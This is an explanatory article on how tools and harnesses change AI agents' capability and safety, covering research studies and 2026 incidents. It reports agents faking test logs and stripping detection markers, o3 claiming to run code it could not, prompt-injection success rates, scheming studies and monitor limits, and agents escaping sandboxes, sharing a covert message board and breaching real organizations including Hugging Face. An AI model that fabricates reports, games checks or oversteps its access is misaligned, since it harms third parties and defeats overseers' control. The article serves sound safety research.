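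Notes can carry this learning into later sessions. Agno, a company that makes software for agents, had GPT-5.6 play the public games and write down what it learned, then gave the notes to a smaller Gemini Flash model. Flash's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, by Agno's own account in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*. The notes probably came from the same games, in which case they would have shown Flash how to win those games rather than how to learn a new one. Such notes could still help an office assistant, which uses the same tools every day.

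ARC-AGI-3 is still a forgiving environment for learning. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and a definite end. A wrong move usually wastes only a turn, and some games let the player undo it. By contrast, an agent learning an unfamiliar payment system by trial and error could spend real money.

### Do agents know what they can do?

An agent choosing between a new tool and a familiar one needs some idea of what it can do with each. Language models make mistakes even about which tools they have. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gave models requests that required a tool when they had no tools, or only irrelevant ones. A model that called a tool anyway was either inventing one or misusing an irrelevant one. Reinforcement learning that improved a model's reasoning also made these errors more common, even when the training consisted of mathematics problems without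 tools. Training the models to avoid the errors made them less useful.

An invented tool call usually fails because the harness has no function of that name. Invented software packages are more dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name and wait for an agent to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, and the figure for open models was 21.7%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different.

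Models have also claimed to use tools they lacked. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organization Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 often said it had run code, though it had no means of doing so in these tests. When users pressed it, it invented details, in one case a 2021 MacBook Pro on which it had supposedly run the code. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that one cause is that the model couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, that reasoning was no longer in its context. Discarding reasoning may therefore make an agent's account of its own actions less reliable, as well as slowing its learning.

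Language models tend to overestimate their chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a task. All were overconfident, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they went on to complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked. Some models, but not all, made better decisions when their context included their earlier failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%.

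An agent's own estimate is therefore poor evidence that it can handle a new tool. The office assistant might say it could post announcements reliably before it had ever used the posting tool. A log of actual calls and their results would be more useful to the company, and also to the assistant if the harness put the log into its context.

### Agents that write their own tools

An agent that can write and run programs can make its own tools. An early example was Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023. It played the building game Minecraft using GPT-4, whose parameters stayed fixed. For each new task, GPT-4 wrote a short program and revised it using error messages and feedback from the game. Once the program worked, Voyager stored it in a library with a description, so that it could find and reuse it later. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier methods.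 It could also use its library to solve unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits the harness and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It starts with a simple programming agent and keeps an archive of versions. In each round, it picks an archived version and has that agent propose and make a change to its own code. It then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on tasks from SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

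Many of the changes, such as viewing part of a file and editing it more precisely, were similar to features that Yang and colleagues had designed by hand for SWE-agent. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Liu and Han found that a recent model does about as well without special editing tools, so a developer might now get less for that money.

This kind of search can also produce agents that cheat. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their agents wrote fake logs of tests they had not run. The researchers used special markers to detect this fabrication and had the system try to reduce the fabrication. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to.

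Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds tools during each task, without the long search beforehand. It starts with little more than a shell, and its instructions encourage the model to write scripts that might help. After each step, the harness prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would be useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for mini-SWE-agent, the harness it is based on, at a slightly higher cost per task. The gain is modest, and Liu and Han's repeated runs show that differences of a few points need careful checking.

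*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a fixed procedure, set by the researchers, for choosing and making changes. The newer system combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program, and lets the agent edit both. The agent's additions included a lasting memory and a way to track its performance, which also helped in new subject areas.

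Astra wrote tools without any such search. ARC Prize tested it in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code in a sandbox. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, model the rules and search for a good sequence of moves. In one maze game with guards, it began with a pathfinding program and later wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. These programs didn't give Astra any new moves, but they let it plan with software suited to the game. ARC Prize says the results measure the model and its tools together, and that they aren't comparable with the human tests, in which players couldn't run code.

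More elaborate systems don't always score higher. One prize-winning entry in ARC Prize's competition got its best score with all of its extra components switched off, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists DreamTeam, in which six agents build and revise a working model of each game, at 38.1% on the public games for $18,000. Most results on this leaderboard are self-reported.

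### Changes that no developer chose

An agent that saves its own tools or notes can change its configuration without the developer deciding on that change. How long the change lasts depends on where the agent saves it. Live-SWE-agent writes its scripts for a single task, so they needn't affect the next one. Voyager's library grows from task to task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can pass an edited harness on to every later version. In all three systems, the developers allowed the agent to make changes but did not choose which ones it made.

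Suppose the company gives the office assistant a shell as well as its posting tool, and lets it keep files between sessions. In response to an ordinary request to make posting faster, the assistant might write a script that sends the newest draft straight to the website. The model and the official list of tools stay the same. But if the harness requires approval only when the assistant calls the posting tool by name, the script may publish a draft that nobody has reviewed.

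The script can't go beyond the assistant's permissions and sandbox unless one of them has a flaw, but it can make routine something that would otherwise have taken the assistant effort. The effect could be similar if the assistant mistakenly noted that announcements no longer needed review. The developer can't judge whether earlier test results still apply without knowing about such changes, so the harness has to record what the agent saves or clear it between sessions. Clearing it would keep the configuration closer to the one the company tested, but the assistant would also forget the 60-character limit every night.

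## Does a model stay as safe when its tools or harness change?

A model's safety score can change when its tools or harness change, either because the model behaves differently or because the test now measures something else, even if the model behaves much as before. Before the office assistant could publish anything, the company measured how often its drafts included a confidential figure. That rate may change once the assistant gains a posting tool or moves to another vendor's harness, even though the model is the same. Similarly, developers who test a model by asking it questions directly and then release it inside an agent are assuming that it will be as safely behaved there.

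### Four ways to ask the same question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared how six models answered safety questions with and without a harness. All six were API versions from February 2026, so the results don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

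Gringras put the 2,617 questions to the models in four ways:

- **Direct:** the model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model can use a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad before it answers.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls answer those, and a final call combines the results.

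Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and, after exclusions, analyzed 60,112 scored answers. The share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both drops from direct questions are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. With map-reduce, the share was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than with direct questions (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

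The ReAct result is weaker evidence about tools than it seems. The model called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with detailed records. Because this harness prompts the model again only after a tool call, the model answered in a single response in about three quarters of these runs, much as it did when asked directly.

The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. The table gives each model's share of safe answers when asked directly and how many percentage points that share changes with each harness.

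| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

(Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy questions, on which every other model did badly, so its total isn't comparable with the rest.)

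The models differed most on sycophancy. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6's share of independent answers fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same questions. Across all the models tested, the change was only 0.4 points.

### When the harness changes the question

Map-reduce did the most damage on TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into smaller ones. Gringras recorded every call in 150 map-reduce runs. In the 75 runs where the original question had answer options, only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the smaller questions included them. The final call included the options again, and the model had to match them to answers mostly written without them.

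To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every call and reran 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely when asked directly and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely. DeepSeek fell from 162 to 101 with map-reduce and rose to 141 once the options were restored. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The added text also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss. On a similar set of questions, asking five models to reason at length changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

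Gringras then measured the effect of question format separately, using 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers from five models.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Changing the format moved the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, far more than ReAct or the critic did. A harness that sent the whole question in each of three model calls, then combined the answers, made almost no difference. With multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. With open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without.

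The gaps between formats come partly from grading, because a program picks out the chosen letter in a multiple-choice answer, while another language model has to judge an open-ended one. The choice of format can still affect which model someone picks as the least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 scored best on the multiple-choice questions (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 scored best on the open-ended ones (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

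Much of the map-reduce loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA therefore came from changing the questions by removing their answer options, at least for four of the five models. Anyone who used this harness for multiple-choice work would still get worse answers, but the loss isn't good evidence that the models became more biased or less truthful. The missing options can't easily explain why Opus became more sycophantic. In the format experiment, Opus did 32.9 points better on open-ended sycophancy questions, and Llama 4 did 14.3 points better. If map-reduce had only removed the options, both models should have improved. Gringras didn't repeat the sycophancy questions with the options restored, so the cause of the split between the two models remains unknown.

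The critic harness kept the options, but the wording of its prompts still changed the models' behaviour. On BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where it doesn't, accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras varied how strongly the review prompts warned about bias. The strongest warning lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral), and made them more likely to answer that the passage didn't contain the answer when it did. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

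These experiments didn't test dangerous tool use, because the three ReAct tools couldn't reach anything outside the conversation. Gringras also left out scheming, deception and knowledge useful for building weapons. The main study used one version of each harness, built mostly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus was excluded, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points.

### Refusing in text and acting anyway

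An agent that writes a refusal may already have done what the user asked. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored both the text and the tool calls of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated tools from six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and asked for data that the models had no permission to access. Many of the requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. One program checked every tool call against fixed rules, and another looked for a refusal in the final message. The study covers 17,420 runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests as a control.

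All six models sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, although it had already called the tools to query clinical data and export a document. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized, they attempted a forbidden call and then refused 219 times, or in about 5% of runs. GPT-5.2 did this most often. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

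Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because a model may have fetched the records, recognized what they were and declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira count the query itself as the violation. A late refusal helps more with some tools than with others. If the office assistant opens a salary file and then refuses to repeat its contents, the figures stay inside the company, but a refusal after it has posted them publicly comes too late to keep them private.

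Cartagena and Teixeira didn't run the same requests without tools, so their results can't show how much the tools changed each model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), which tested an older model. A browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

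The wording of the system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 16% of runs when the prompt encouraged tool use and in 73% when it urged caution. Claude avoided them in 74% and 95% of runs, respectively. DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception, as its avoidance rate rose from 21% with a neutral prompt to 50% with encouragement. With encouragement, it made about half as many tool calls of any kind, so it had fewer chances to make a forbidden one.

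It is also unclear what Claude's high scores measure. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. But in 74% of runs, Claude called no tool at all. Among runs with at least one call, all six models scored between 11% and 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from following the rules better. This may be too harsh, since making no call is the right response to a forbidden request, and their adjustment excludes the runs with no calls. Still, the results don't show whether Claude would be as careful in a job that needed constant tool use.

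Blocking the forbidden calls reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The harness blocked the calls, which would otherwise have exposed the secrets. A company that loosens an agent's permissions can therefore make the agent less safe even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

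### What a search tool brings into the context

The text a tool returns can also affect a model. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open-weight models harmful requests along with real web pages on the same subjects. They collected 1,405 pages for 320 requests and rated how strongly each page encouraged or discouraged the harmful behaviour. GPT-4o then scored the models' responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Their method, AgentREVEAL, compares four conditions.

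| Condition | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No web page | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model fetches the page after receiving the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Model fetches the page first and then receives the harmful request | 2.44 |

When the model fetched a page after the harmful request, 47.1% of responses scored at least 3, compared with 28.7% when there was no page. Pasting the page into the prompt produced most of the increase in the average score, so the page's text had more effect than the tool call. The timing of the call also had some effect. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has started to act on it.

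Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour made the models more compliant, with an average score of 2.25. After reading a page about evacuation procedures for fire wardens, one model wrote a detailed bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. The harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page, which suggests that the topic prompted the model to use what it already knew. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The instructions to fetch and use a page were the same in both cases, so they alone can't explain the higher score.

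Most closed models were much less affected. Discouraging pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.61. Fetching the page first made DeepSeek-V3 more compliant, the opposite of the usual result. In all these tests, the researchers chose the page. When they let models decide whether to search, 10 of 11 searched for at least 5% of the harmful requests, but this check didn't measure how harmful the final answers were.

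A change in what a search tool returns can make an agent more reliable too. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests a search tool that can refuse to return results and explain why. With Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, explained refusals made the models decline unanswerable questions 243% more often and cut invented answers by 84%, while accuracy on answerable questions stayed the same. The refusals did little for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. For these two, the paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt. A developer who replaced Haiku with Opus and kept the same search tool could therefore lose most of the benefit of the refusals.

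### The same attacks in three harnesses

Differences between harnesses are much larger when an attacker tries to misuse an agent. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents 128 prompt-injection cases, each combining a user's harmless request with an attacker's hidden instruction, for example to weaken a security setting or send out a password. The agent works through three user messages in a sandbox with simulated services. GPT-5.4 then judges from the full record whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

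The researchers tested 14 model-harness pairs and ran every case three times. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses, and the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, a gap of 42 points. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, because the standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 4.5 points for any pair in the table. The ranking of models also changed. DeepSeek and GLM were about equally vulnerable in OpenClaw, but DeepSeek was far more vulnerable in Hermes.

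An agent can also resist more attacks simply because it completes fewer tasks. DeepSeek completed 94.5% of the users' tasks in OpenClaw but only 80.0% in Nanobot, so unfinished work may explain part of its lower attack success rate in Nanobot. This explanation doesn't fit GLM, which completed between 92.9% and 96.8% of tasks in every harness. Recognizing a risk didn't always prevent an attack either. In OpenClaw, GLM explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded.

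Bai and colleagues compared whole harnesses, so their results can't show which part of a harness protected GLM. Attacks on the harness's own settings succeeded most often in all three harnesses. The study tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 only in OpenClaw, where attacks succeeded 75.6% and 47.7% of the time, respectively, so it gives no evidence of how these models would do in other harnesses.

### Scheming and the removal of one tool

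An agent schemes when it covertly pursues a goal that its developer or user didn't intend. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues placed agents in four realistic settings that gave them chances to protect themselves, acquire resources or preserve their goals. According to Elstner's summary on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, agents almost never schemed by default. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts the researchers wrote to encourage independence and goal pursuit could raise the rate sharply, but instructions taken from real harnesses rarely did.

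With such a prompt, agents in one configuration schemed 59% of the time. Removing one tool cut the rate to 7% according to Elstner, or 3% according to the paper's abstract.

A drop like this could reflect a loss of ability rather than a weaker inclination to scheme. If the scheme depended on that tool, the agent could no longer carry it out, though it might have schemed another way if it had found one. If the agent could still have schemed with its remaining tools, the drop would be a change in propensity. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling the agent to carry out the scheme without the tool and seeing whether it succeeds. Either way, a developer who had tested this agent before adding the tool would have badly underestimated how often it would scheme afterwards.

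*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for scheming in 400 scenarios. It varied four factors: a long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of replacement, hints about how to scheme, and monitoring. With none of these, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points. With a long-term goal, four of the models schemed in 74% to 81% of runs.

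These rates are much higher than those Hopman, Elstner and colleagues found, partly because this study included only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed after receiving a goal and a hint. The researchers warn that the rates don't estimate how often agents scheme in real use.

Their automatic monitor may also count too many runs as scheming. In a sample that people had labelled, it caught 100% of the scheming runs, and its accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) were both 83.03%. This combination is possible only if the monitor flagged every run in the sample, so the check gives no evidence that the monitor can recognize runs that aren't scheming. The effect of a long-term goal is probably too large to be just a monitoring error, but the 22% to 32% baseline is much less certain.

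Ruan and colleagues didn't add or remove tools within a scenario, so they can't confirm the effect of removing one. Giving the agent a detailed hint is roughly comparable to adding a tool, because either can show it a way to act on its goal. Replacing a light hint with a detailed one raised o1's rate from 71% to 98% but Claude's only from 63% to 69%. Both studies also found that monitoring can backfire. When the prompt stated that someone was watching the agent's actions but not its reasoning, the rates for o1, o4-mini and Claude rose by about 5 points. Elstner reports increases of up to 25% with more oversight in some cases.

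### Small averages and large exceptions

Harnesses can have little effect on average and still make a particular model much less safe. Gringras calculated that the choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The harness figure is low because two of the three harnesses had little effect and because models' scores moved in opposite directions, as those of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 did on sycophancy. The figure is useful for judging whether harnesses generally make models less safe, but a company using one model with one harness needs the result for that pair, not an average or another model's result.

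Gringras estimated the reliability of a single score combining several safety tests at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to use the score as a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

The size of the effect also seems to depend on what the change does. ReAct and the critic barely changed the average, and they left the question the same and gave the model no way to affect anything outside the conversation. The larger effects came from harnesses that changed the question or the instructions, from web pages on a harmful topic, and from configurations in which an agent could carry out an attack or a scheme. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of safety. None of them added the same tool to many models under ordinary instructions and measured how often each model caused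 harm, which would best answer the question for the office assistant.

The low default rate of scheming is reassuring, but it makes changes in that rate harder to detect. If an agent misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000, a tool that triples the rate will probably go unnoticed in a test of 100 runs. Adversarial prompts make such effects visible by raising the rate, but we can't tell from a drop from 59% to 7% under those prompts how much the tool matters under ordinary ones.

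The company can rerun its test of the assistant's drafts after adding the posting tool, but it has to check that the test still measures the same thing. The assistant may now post some announcements straight to the website without saving a draft. The test would then find fewer confidential figures even if the assistant disclosed them just as often, and it would miss the ones the public could read.

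## How can an agent's real access differ from what was tested?

The company knows it gave the office assistant a posting tool, so it can at least check whether its old test still works. But an agent may also have access that nobody meant to give it. In 2026, four AI developers acknowledged that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection.

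### Assumed and actual access

What an agent can reach during a test (its actual access) may differ from what the evaluators believe it can reach (its assumed access). The test result is evidence only about an agent with the actual access, because the evaluators' beliefs don't affect what happens when the agent calls a tool.

Suppose the company tests the office assistant in a copy of its network and believes the copy is cut off from the web. If a connection is still open, the assistant may look up answers online, and its score will overstate what it can do offline. The assistant can also have less access than the company believes. If a firewall silently blocks every post, a test for leaks will find none, and the company may conclude that the assistant is careful.

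The instructions can also describe the agent's access incorrectly. This may change what the agent does, even though it doesn't change what the agent can reach. For example, an agent told that it is in a simulation may attack a real website because it assumes the site is fake.

### One testing company and four developers

Irregular, a security company, tests the hacking skills of new models for several AI developers. In a typical exercise, the model tries to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking so that they can measure the model's full ability. Safety then depends heavily on keeping the model inside the simulation.

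Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during Irregular's tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection that neither company had noticed. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found all three cases by the next day. The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The two affected organizations it had reached had not noticed them.

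Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the problems to one scenario, in which the model plays a malicious employee of an invented company. Irregular had checked whether the company's name was in use but missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The instructions gave the model the target's addresses inside the simulation, and the model stayed there in nearly every run, but in a handful it targeted the real domain instead.

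Other developers had used the same tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had notified it on 29 July of a case. Meta confirmed another in early August and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, quoted by Willison. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) then asked Meta what the misconfiguration was, what isolation it had intended, and when and how it had detected the activity. Google's case happened in May but became public only on 18 September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July, and Google saw no need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended.

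| Model | Real systems it reached | What it did about signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's, in four runs | Recognized that they were real in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, one of them a security company's | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's internal research model | One company's | Stopped |
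| OpenAI models | One website | Mistook the site for part of the test |
| Meta's Muse Spark | One outside service | Not stated |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies' | Stopped each time, according to Google |

These cases are strong evidence that an agent's real access can differ from what developers assume. Four developers relied on the same untested assumption about one supplier's machines, so their agreement didn't make it more likely to be true. The error was also hard to spot from the results. Irregular estimates that it showed up in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and the logs of a hacking test contain a lot of suspicious activity even when the test runs as planned.

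These incidents are weaker evidence about behaviour. Anthropic considers them closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than a failure of the model's values, since it had told the models that nothing they could reach was real. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse because it continued after recognizing a real company, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

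Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, and the newest one appears in only one run. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, also does not measure how often Claude would attack a real company if it had the chance. In two of the three incidents, the model looked elsewhere only after it had failed to reach its simulated target, so the rate depends on how often models fail to reach their targets in the simulation.

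### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skill. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one intended only for internal research, were looking for the test's solutions. Unlike the agents on Irregular's machines, which had an open connection that nobody had noticed, these models had no direct connection and broke through the barrier.

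OpenAI had assumed that each agent worked alone in a sandbox and could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. But that service could itself reach the internet, and many agents shared one login that let them write to the service. From May onwards, agents used it to leave notes for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, they built this message board without exploiting any flaw. They did exploit flaws, some previously unknown, to reach the internet.

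So the agents had wider access than OpenAI believed even before they attacked anything, and they then widened it further. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the attack on Hugging Face was a reachable capability, because the agents could obtain the access it required. An evaluator who checks only the starting connections will miss such capabilities, and models that are better at hacking will probably have more of them.

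OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem. The dates come from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue.
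- **4 to 7 July:** the agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** agents got back onto the internet by another route and started a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.
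- **19 and 20 July:** an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the attack.

The early July repairs removed particular flaws but kept the assumption that the package service was a safe boundary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed the warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

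This incident is better evidence of misbehaviour than Irregular's cases, because the agents defeated controls designed to stop them. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. But the test also put unusual pressure on the agents. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that using the harness and system prompt from its Codex product could cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the rate under the test's simpler prompts.

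The unintended access also invalidated the test as a measure of skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents were involved, and within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. A high score from those runs would reflect the agents' success in sharing a shortcut, not the ability of a single isolated agent to find and exploit a flaw.

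### When the access was intended

In tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do under conditions like those of a human attacker. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

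AISI knew that the agents had a network connection but misjudged what they would do with it. It had opened the connection so that they could download tools, and it meant them to attack only the simulated network. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits but, according to OpenAI's account of 4 August, didn't explain how they could use the internet. The same access can become more dangerous when only the model changes. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

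AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. No system was monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. That is about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 1 in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in the 44 runs of the five other models. But the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. Because an early run widened the access available in later ones, the 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would behave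 this way without such help.

The AISI runs are more informative about behaviour than Irregular's, because AISI had not told the agents that they had no internet access. They still don't show what the agents would do if they clearly understood that real people were involved. AISI can't yet say when the agents realized this, and describes the evidence as mixed. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds. Agents sometimes misbehaved even with the correct instructions, so the error can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

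### Tools that change under the same name

An agent's access can also change after evaluators have checked it. Irregular points out that after a test's designers confirm that an invented company's name is free, someone may register a real domain that matches it. According to OpenAI's technical report, several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can together open a gap.

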